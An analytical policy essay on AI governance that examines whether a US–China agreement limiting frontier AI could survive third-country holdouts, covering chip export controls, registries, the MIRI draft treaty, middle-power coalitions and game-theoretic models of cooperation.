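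Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands was among the agreement's ten signatories. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within days, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), but it isn't clear that they did. Some EU members worried that Washington's rules were too broad and might restrict Europe's freedom to make its own technology policy, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). BIS announced a licence requirement for chips going to Singapore the day Singapore signed, so signing doesn't guarantee easier access to chips.

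The declaration doesn't name China, but Beijing took it as hostile. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI. American politicians are blunter about the chip rules. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, saying the best chips are "not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

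That makes these coalitions awkward to use for a joint policy with China. Their members joined partly for protection from Beijing and would have to enforce limits that Beijing had helped write. China would be relying on customer checks designed to catch Chinese companies. The two governments could still act separately, with Washington restricting chips through its partners and Beijing restricting its own chips and models. But China would want some assurance that the restrictions on outsiders weren't also being used to tighten those on China.

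### What gets through

Smuggling into China suggests how much a determined buyer can obtain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled there. A single developer with all of them could have completed a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about six weeks. An older estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

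China's chips are spread among many buyers and thousands of intermediaries in a huge market. A smaller country trying to collect 300,000 in one place would find it much harder to go unnoticed. But 3,000 chips, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, would be less than 0.5% of what Epoch AI estimates China obtained.

Enforcement also depends on whether American agencies agree. Bessent said in November that several of them wanted to put Megaspeed, a company suspected of smuggling chips to China, on the Entity List. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why Commerce hadn't acted on a classified warning about the company in May, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*.

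Chips that outsiders already own are a bigger gap than smuggled ones. Third countries hold roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, which would keep working for years after an embargo. Washington could forbid certain uses, but if an owner ignored the order, Washington could only refuse future sales. The owner would fall behind as American companies bought newer chips, but it might finish one or two dangerous training runs first.

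Gaming graphics cards add to the stock of chips that can run AI, with tens of millions sold each year. Ten million high-end cards would equal about 1.7 million H100s in theoretical computing power. Home internet connections are slow, so these cards matter much more for running and adapting models than for training new ones. Governments couldn't restrict them without licensing an ordinary consumer product.

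### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. The owner would report every sale or move, and inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips. Parts of such a system already exist. American-owned data centres in the five newly licensed countries need no licence, but their suppliers must tell BIS each month how many chips they sent, to whom and where. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

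*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread one training run over many buildings. Inspectors could start at once by counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

Location checks would reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

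maximum distance ≈ 100 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip in Johor answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres. If a smuggler moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip can delay its reply but can't send it faster than light allows. The weakness is that a smuggler who extracted the chip's cryptographic key could leave a cheap device in Johor to answer in its place.

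The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. China has been suspicious of the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, contained tracking or remote shutdown features. A joint registry would have to show where chips are without letting either government switch off the other's chips.

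Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is being used for. One proposal would limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with other groups. That would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for a large training run. The methods that let volunteers train models over the internet would weaken this limit.

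Another proposal is to have each chip count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but engineers built them to find faults, and users can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take leading companies between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Work begun in 2026 would therefore produce a usable system between about 2032 and 2034. He finds more generally that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed.

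### Is computing too general to govern?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the whole approach in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025). He argues that AI is one use of a worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software, not a separate technology that governments can isolate. Governing AI through computing, he says, would mean supervising that entire system, including its harmless uses.

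Defenders of chip controls reply that large-scale AI training is a special case. In Ansari's summary, they argue that computing is "detectable", "excludable" and "quantifiable". A big data centre uses a lot of electricity, a few companies can refuse to supply the centre, and regulators can count its operations. Algorithms and model weights have none of these three properties.

How far each side is right depends on the size of the computation. Hardly anyone connects 300,000 advanced chips for anything except AI, so a rule about such clusters would not affect most computing. But thousands of universities, hospitals and companies have 35 H100s or could rent them, and a rule covering them all would be the kind of general supervision Mueller objects to.

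His objection also gets stronger over time. Even if training methods improve at the slowest estimated rate, in about four years governments would have to monitor clusters of 3,000 chips to keep today's frontier abilities from outsiders. The registry might be ready by then, but secure metering probably wouldn't be.

### Strong against large runs, weak against copies

Chip controls would be most effective against a company or state that tried to train at 10²⁷ FLOP for the first time. Humain and G42 depend on American licences for chips on that scale. Mistral and the South Korean teams can buy chips freely today, but each would need a cluster many times larger than its present one, and Washington would have months to intervene while they placed the orders. Intervening would be politically difficult, since it would mean treating allies as Washington now treats China.

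Controls are much weaker against developers such as Sber and MBZUAI that are content to stay a year or so behind the frontier. An embargo would raise such a developer's costs and delay its next cluster, but it wouldn't prevent the next model unless China also refused to supply chips and the embargo lasted until the developer's existing chips wore out.

Chip controls would only partly bind decentralized groups. These groups can gather small numbers of chips that nobody is tracking, but to approach the frontier they would have to attract owners of large data centres, whom a registry would cover.

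Chip controls hardly affect people who already have a model's weights, unless they want to run many copies at once. An attack that needed a thousand copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 35,000 H100s, and a cloud company might notice a customer renting that many.

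## How could other states be brought into the deal?

Chip controls can keep a French or Emirati developer from training a frontier model, but not from publishing a smaller one. To prevent that, Washington and Beijing need the developer's own government to pass and enforce a law. They could offer benefits to any state that joins the deal, make trade or aid depend on joining, seek an order from the UN Security Council, or encourage similar national laws without a treaty. Benefits are probably the most promising option, although the two governments would have to share things they now compete to sell.

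### Benefits for members

The best precedent for an agreement that any state may join is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund that covered developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member state eventually joined.

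An AI agreement could offer members time on the founding states' chips, warnings of serious incidents and help with testing. In a post on states that stay outside such an agreement, MIRI also proposes that richer members share the cost of monitoring, which would burden small economies most.

These benefits are worth little while anyone can download a strong Chinese model for free, and would be worth more if releases were limited. Even then, a country that gives up training large models has to get them from another country, whereas one that gave up ozone-destroying chemicals could still buy refrigerators that used something else. France has a serious AI developer of its own, so the benefits give it less reason to join than they give a state without one.

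### Conditions on trade and aid

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with them. MIRI suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-members, whose companies could otherwise undercut rivals that pay for safety checks. The United States could also offer chip licences and lower tariffs, and China could offer loans.

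Threatening to withhold chips would work best on a country like South Korea, which sells to both powers, and worst on Russia or North Korea, which Washington has already cut off. Both powers would have to carry out the threat, since Huawei could supply a few thousand chips to a state that Washington had refused. A government might also sign to get the chips and then not enforce the deal's rules, and outsiders might not notice until a developer published a forbidden model. Pressure can also backfire. The June order against Anthropic gave South Korea a reason to plan its own cybersecurity model.

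### A Security Council resolution

Only the Security Council could bind a state against its will. Under the UN Charter, it can order all 193 member states to act if it decides that something threatens international peace. Nine of its fifteen members must vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) may vote against.

The obvious model is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from private actors. A similar resolution on AI could require states to keep dangerous models from criminals, which was Bessent's aim in May. But Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organization acting without the lawful authority of any state. MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and Russia's Sber arguably have that authority, so a resolution with the same definition might not cover them, even though they are among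 the developers most likely to publish what the US and China withhold.

The votes for a UN Security Council resolution would be hard to get. France and Russia would have to accept limits on Mistral and Sber, or at least abstain, since an abstention doesn't block a resolution. Trump would have to support the kind of worldwide rule he has consistently opposed. A resolution can also become less effective after it passes. Russia voted for sanctions on North Korea for years, then in March 2024 vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. States without a permanent seat may also resent having the Council set the rules. India complained in 2004 that the Council was taking on the power to legislate for the world.

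### Parallel national laws

Countries could also pass similar laws without any treaty. Dozens ban human reproductive cloning under their own laws, even though about four years of UN talks on a treaty produced only a non-binding declaration in 2005. This precedent is encouraging, but it may not carry over to AI, because few people wanted to clone a human being, while nearly every government wants capable AI.

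The EU, California and South Korea already attach safety duties to the largest training runs, so governments could align their tests fairly easily. None of these laws caps training. A country that capped only its own developers would lose business to countries that didn't, so each government would probably wait for the others to act. And without a treaty, no government would have the right to inspect another's data centres.

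### The MIRI draft

The most detailed plan for covering every country is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that such a system could plausibly cause human extinction, and that even a 10 percent chance justifies a halt that might last decades. It estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped. The draft therefore starts with those two countries but aims to include all the others.

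| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Operating a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
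| Research that would make general AI much more capable or cheaper to train | Monitored or banned |

These limits would rule out many of the best-known models that outsiders have trained from scratch. Switzerland's Apertus, Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra, the largest K2 Horizon model and Japan's LLM-jp-3 172B each took more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. India's Sarvam 105B would fall in the middle band, so its engineers would have had to show their code and data to international staff, then wait for an American and a Chinese inspector in their data centre to sign off.

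Most fine-tuning would stay legal. T-Bank's adaptation of Qwen3-32B took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the level at which monitoring starts.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because very few individuals own that many. At half their top speed in an eight-bit number format, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit also covers memory. Together, 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, less than the 1,400 gigabytes Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up even when compressed. People could keep their copies of the model, but they would have to use a monitored facility to run it at a useful speed.

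An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical staff's decisions. The Council could add members, but MIRI's *Summary* says it would consist of those two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately". Other members of the agreement could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore their suggestions. The Council's own amendments would bind everyone as soon as both powers agreed, whereas an amendment to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

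### What the draft does about non-members

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state that stayed out. They would also need the Council's permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which includes the processors in nearly all current phones and laptops. If the Council refused all these sales, staying out would be ruinous for most economies.

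Non-members could still rent monitored chips inside member states, unless members banned that too. The draft encourages members to spy on AI projects in non-member states and promises asylum to whistleblowers. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. It could declare itself bound by the agreement, as it has with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If a developer still tried to build superintelligence, members could take "Protective Actions". They would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each action. A state leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters. After it left, it could still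 be a target of Protective Actions.

### Enforcement, power and legitimacy

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inside a member state, police and sales records would help. In a non-member state, agencies might have only satellites and informants. A site with 1,000 H100s running at the same speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Under the plan, agencies could therefore probably detect an attempt to train a frontier model, but might well miss another model like K2 Horizon.

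The draft would also give two governments control over what everyone else may train. It accepts that officials could abuse powers to monitor chips and researchers, but argues that the present course is worse because it may leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That argument assumes that somebody will build superintelligence fairly soon. A government that doubts this will compare the draft with the present, in which no foreign inspector can stop its universities from training a model.

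The draft is legally weakest on the use of force. It presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, so a non-member that trained another model like Apertus could in principle face Protective Actions, though these would have to be necessary and proportionate. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would extend that to an imminent attack, but few to a training run. Members could promise not to object to a strike, but they can't sign away the rights of a state that never joined. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes with an admission that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

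Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole plan at once. They suggest starting with a joint promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. In the second stage, officials would set up secure channels and give advance notice of large training runs. The United States and China would then test limits on each other before asking other states to join. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles part of the second stage. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for the full agreement did not exist.

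### Starting from the middle powers

Other proposals start without the United States and China. One would create a coalition of middle powers. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with non-members and impose heavier penalties as a non-member's research became more dangerous, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. The coalition would aim its penalties mainly at the United States and China, until each decided it was better off joining.

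The population test is harder to pass. The EU and Japan together have more than a fifth of the world's output but only about 7 percent of its people. The EU and India would meet both tests, with roughly 21 percent of output and 23 percent of people. Without India, the coalition would need many large countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

Middle powers have one strong means of pressure, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control most of the bottlenecks in chipmaking. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend heavily on American protection, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. A critic of the proposal similarly argued that Washington could offer each member a separate reason to leave. A defender of the proposal conceded that the first version didn't deal with this, and suggested heavy penalties for leaving.

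Forethought, a research group, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence first, after which the United States might produce 99 percent of the world's output. It therefore advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use America's need for their help in beating China as leverage. That leverage would shrink if the United States and China stopped racing, so a government that followed this advice might have reason to fear a deal between them.

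The backers of middle-power treaties are mostly researchers and campaigners, and no government is known to have adopted any of their texts. The wider campaign for a treaty began before the US–China talks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning all training above an agreed size and creating an agency to enforce the ban. Miotti, by then head of the campaign group ControlAI, was still calling for a treaty in June 2026 in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

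### What multilateral statements encourage

Governments have so far agreed much more easily on spreading AI than on limiting it. On 23 July 2026 the 21 APEC economies, including the United States, China and Russia, backed open-source models with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, called the statement APEC's first on AI to secure ministers' cooperation on open source. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, said the phrase suits governments that are wary of open models but want to test and use them.

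APEC statements aren't binding, and the ministers are not known to have defined "strong security assurance". That vagueness could be useful. If Washington and Beijing agreed that the phrase means passing certain tests before release, they could tell Japan, South Korea, Canada and even Russia that those countries had already accepted the principle. They couldn't say this to India, the EU or the Gulf states, which don't belong to APEC.

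Xi has gone further in promoting open models. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). BRICS members include Russia, Iran, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. In July, he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices".

UN bodies also tend to favour openness. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, includes open AI models in the "digital public goods" it promotes. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. Both cover only non-military AI, and the panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so neither can set limits on models.

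A government that has endorsed these statements could fairly ask why it should now forbid its developers to publish model weights. A deal that limited only models that failed a dangerous-capability test would be easier to reconcile with the statements than a ban on open weights for models above a certain size.

### Competing for the same countries

Washington and Beijing would have to restrain the same countries they are trying to win as customers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, described the American aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware all over the world" (quoted in Werbach, 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*), meaning that as much of the world's AI use as possible should run on American products. China offers free models and cheap infrastructure. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reported in September that both countries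 were courting South-East Asia while looking for common ground on AI's risks.

Suppose both powers asked Malaysia to stop its developers from publishing dangerous models, and Malaysia refused. Washington could withhold chips, but Malaysia might then buy them from Huawei. An American company might likewise offer Malaysia a discount if Beijing withheld its newest models. Each power would do best if the other punished Malaysia, and Malaysia would know that. India and the United Arab Emirates are in an even better position to play one side against the other, because both belong to BRICS and signed the American declaration in San Francisco.

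After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed with five other exporters to common limits on nuclear sales, even though the two were competing for allies around the world. They gave up fairly little, since neither had built its foreign policy around selling reactors. The United States and China would give up much more by restraining their AI customers, so they would probably need to announce the same conditions together and disclose their sales to each other.

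### The complaint of being frozen out

The MIRI draft would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP but let members go on using older models under supervision. The largest American training runs are now probably around 10²⁷ FLOP, so a country without such a model could use only about a thousandth of that compute to train one while the halt lasted. The rule would be the same for everyone, but the United States would keep most of its lead. Other states could object to this on much the same grounds as India objects to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

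The best way to bring other states in is probably to guarantee them access to the AI systems that members consider safe. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar with reactor fuel, keeping a reserve in Kazakhstan for states that lose their normal supply through no fault of their own. An AI version could store the weights of approved American and Chinese models in monitored data centres in several countries, where neither government could switch them off alone. Washington would have to give up the power it used against foreign customers in June. Otherwise, Japan or France would have good reason to distrust any promise of access.

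Scher and colleagues mention a stronger guarantee, though they intend it to discourage the two powers from leaving the agreement. The United States and China could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate it if either power left. This would also give the host countries something to bargain with.

A slowdown would also be easier to accept than a freeze. In July, researchers published a plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), for a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with development spread over perhaps a decade. Companies in several countries would keep building larger models, slowly and under supervision. Mistral could keep growing, but only if the deal let developers that are behind move faster than the leaders. The United States and China would also have to let other governments help set the pace,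 which neither has offered to do.

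## Does one holdout undo a two-party deal?

If France, Russia or the Emirates stayed out of a US–China deal, a sceptic could call the deal pointless. The argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody needs to release a capable model's weights only once, because nobody can recall the copies.
2. Many developers could release such weights.
3. A deal between two governments binds only the developers under their authority.
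4. So the deal can't prevent the release.

Some simple arithmetic makes the argument look strong. Suppose N developers remain outside the deal and each independently releases a dangerous model with probability p. Each holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so

chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses p = 5 percent. The last column assumes that each developer faces the same choice five times, for example once a year with each new model.

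| Outsiders | One decision each | Five decisions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 23% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 92% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

On these assumptions, even very cautious outsiders would eventually release something the deal was meant to withhold.

### The most optimistic judge decides

A holdout could undo the deal without being reckless or greedy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some action alone. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. One favourable estimate is enough for the action to go ahead, so the group acts more often than it should. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide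 against it, but the twentieth goes ahead, and temperatures fall for everyone.

In their model, each estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten.

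Obeying national law doesn't solve the problem because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, if every developer did what its own government allowed, the most permissive government would in effect decide for the world. They suggest that everyone able to act should share information, hold a vote or at least demand a wider margin of benefit before acting alone. Such restraint has worked for a short time. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA, and they did so until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines in February 1975.

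The paper also raises the objection to its own advice that many people who defied their peers did a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. A reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats this as a reason to reject the argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The disagreement matters less for model weights than it seems, because the curse applies only where a release would do more harm than good, and the argument doesn't identify which models those are, though testing might.

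### How many outsiders, and how independent?

The sceptic's calculation leaves out the risk without a deal. About two dozen organisations in the United States and China work at the frontier, according to Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). If those 24 and ten outsiders each had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one release would be 83 percent without a deal. A deal that stopped all 24 would reduce it to 40 percent, which is still high but about half the original risk.

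Ten is also a high estimate for the number of outsiders. Only a few developers in third countries have models close to the Chinese ones, and none is known to have trained a model on the scale of today's largest runs.

The assumption of 5 percent, on the other hand, is too low for some outsiders. Mistral, MBZUAI and Sber have all published their strongest recent models. If each had a 50 percent chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of the three would do so is 88 percent. Counting outsiders is therefore less useful than asking what the two or three most willing to publish can build.

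Outsiders do not decide independently. Most use American-designed chips, many start from Chinese base models, and pressure from Washington and Beijing would reach several of them at once. Suppose joint pressure has a 90 percent chance of restraining all ten outsiders, and if it fails, each has a 50 percent chance of releasing a model. Each developer then has a 5 percent chance of release overall, but the chance of at least one release is about 10 percent, compared with 40 percent if the ten decided independently. The two governments would get most of the benefit from a few effective forms of shared pressure, without having to win over every developer.

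The sceptical argument is probably weakest where it assumes a "capable" holdout. Today's outsiders don't have a model as strong as the ones a deal would withhold, so they can't release one. On general tests, France's best model is 33 index points behind the American leader. A holdout can undo the deal only once it has caught up with whatever the deal holds back, so how long that takes matters a lot.

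### How much time would a deal buy?

Consider a hypothetical deal that freezes American and Chinese models at their present level. Outsiders are 10 points behind on some index of ability, and they keep improving:

months to catch up = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

If outsiders gain 15 points a year, they pass the frozen frontier in 8 months. If new weights and chips stop reaching them and they gain only 5 points a year, they need 24 months, so cutting off those supplies adds 16 months. These numbers are invented, and real progress on an index is rarely so steady, but they show why a deal that limits training but lets companies keep publishing weights would lose much of its benefit.

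*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gets a similar result from a more detailed model of two countries. A follower starts six months behind a leader that then stops. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month. At first this learning supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress, but there is less to learn as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

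Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario, not to make a forecast. The follower in that scenario is a rival great power, presumably China. A French or Korean developer has far fewer chips and probably relies even more on what others publish, so a halt in both leading countries should slow it more.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone would gain six months and a joint halt a couple of years, so bringing in China would add perhaps a year and a half. They support the estimate with Artificial Analysis's comparison of countries' models, which is better evidence about past releases than about what outsiders would do once the leaders had stopped.

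### What could anyone do with two years?

The most obvious use is to repair software before attackers get a model that can find its flaws. Anthropic began doing this with Mythos in April. Its Project Glasswing helped selected organisations secure their systems, and by July it had expanded to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

Extra time helps only if defenders use it quickly enough. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that gives a new model to selected defenders first and publishes it later. The defenders get a real head start if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. With random waiting times of the kind Commey assumes, the probability is

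P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the delay before publication, with time measured in years. The same formula can describe a deal if τ is the time until an outsider releases a comparable model. Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, so well-resourced attackers need a little over a year on average to find a substitute. The table uses this baseline for the two hypothetical delays above.

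| Average time defenders need | Head start with an 8-month delay | Head start with a 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 58% | 68% |
| 2 years | 21% | 33% |

Tripling the delay adds 10 to 12 percentage points, while speeding up defenders adds about 35. Governments would gain little from the extra time a deal gave them if they were slow to use it.

Withholding a model also delays defenders who weren't selected for access, which could include a hospital in Kenya. In Commey's baseline, they wait about 17 months for a substitute, longer than the attackers, who can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries. To avoid this delay, Washington and Beijing would have to give defenders in third countries access to the withheld models, perhaps through a monitored service.

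A holdout that is two years behind is tolerable to someone who wants time to patch banks and power grids, but two years is far too short for some other purposes. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts until researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They think this could take decades. Anyone who believes that the first superintelligence would kill everyone can't accept a holdout even two years behind, so their plan has to cover every country.

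### How a deal could strengthen holdouts

Limits in the United States and China might drive researchers and investors elsewhere. Neither country has accepted any limits, so there is no direct evidence of this yet, but trade offers a partial analogy. According to China Focus, China's share of American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, while total imports kept rising because companies bought more from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Of the Japanese multinationals operating in China between 2012 and 2022, 43 percent expanded in other countries while keeping their Chinese operations.

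AI researchers could probably move more easily than factories. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a few hundred arrivals could transform a laboratory in Paris or Abu Dhabi. But they would need chips, and most large clusters outside the US and China either belong to American companies or depend on American licences. A ban on publishing weights should drive away fewer people than a ban on training the largest models, which would leave many researchers without the work they want to do. Under a publishing ban they could carry on at home, so those who left would mainly be people who care strongly about openness.

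Customers would move more readily. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that the June order against Anthropic gave companies and governments reason to evaluate Chinese open models as a safeguard against being cut off. If Chinese companies also stopped publishing models, those customers would turn to whoever still did. That would increase the reward for releasing a model and probably raise p, each outsider's probability of doing so. In the earlier example, a deal cut the chance of a release from 83 to 40 percent. If the deal also doubled p to 10 percent, the chance would be 65 percent, and more than half of that reduction would be lost.

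Outsiders could also weaken the deal without releasing anything, by making the two parties distrust each other. Beijing might suspect an American company of training a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi, and Washington might suspect a Chinese one of doing so in Malaysia. The deal could cover both cases, since each government can regulate its own companies abroad. An Emirati or Malaysian developer would be harder to cover if it had no formal link to the United States or China but relied on one of them for money and engineers.

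In Gan's model, an agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter secret progress costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. That cost rises over time because both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but one that broke it after two years would need less than six. In his main example, cooperation becomes unsustainable after about 19 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never begins. Gan doesn't include third countries, but monitoring data centres in Johor and Riyadh as well would presumably raise the cost.

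A successful holdout might also give a party grounds to leave. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a fundamental change of circumstances sometimes justifies withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks a likely case is a non-member that gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. But the article applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators in 2026 could hardly claim that they did not foresee this one.

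Finke's better suggestion is an explicit right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. The members could then respond before a holdout finished building. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice. A shorter notice period protects the members from a holdout but also makes it easier for either of them to use a holdout as an excuse to withdraw.

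### Why others might not join

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental treaties, where countries that stay out get cleaner air without cutting their own pollution. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asks which agreements can survive when no one can force countries to take part. In a simple version of his model, each country that restrains itself loses c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit d. If z countries restrain themselves, each of them gets dz − c, while each outsider gets dz.

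Take c = 10 and d = 6.

| Countries that restrain themselves | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 |

Two countries will stay in an agreement because both know that if one left, the other would lose 4 by continuing alone, so it would stop too and both would end up with nothing. With three countries, each has an incentive to leave. The remaining two would still gain 2 each by continuing, so they can't credibly threaten to stop, and the country that left would get 12 instead of 8.

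In Barrett's model, the more there is to gain from cooperation, the fewer countries can sustain full cooperation, because a small group already benefits enough to carry on without the others. He concludes that it is harder to stop countries from staying out than to make members keep their promises. The Montreal Protocol on ozone restricted trade with non-members for that reason, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such penalty.

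This is encouraging for a two-country deal but discouraging for its expansion. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, because the two countries are influential and other governments will come to understand the risks. But in Barrett's model, a government that fully agreed with MIRI about the danger might still prefer to let the two powers carry the burden.

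Barrett assumes that all countries are identical and that each one's restraint adds the same benefit. AI differs in two ways, which have opposite implications for a two-party deal. The United States and China have most of the capability, so their restraint is worth far more than anyone else's. But one release of model weights can cancel much of what everyone else has achieved, whereas a country that ignores an environmental treaty only adds its own pollution.

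### Which deals depend on outsiders?

Outsiders can do almost nothing to undermine an agreement to share incident alerts. If an AI system attacked a Chinese bank, a warning from Washington would be useful whoever had built the system. It might be most useful when the culprit was in a third country, because each power would otherwise probably suspect the other. The two governments would still miss incidents that outsiders kept to themselves, as they do now.

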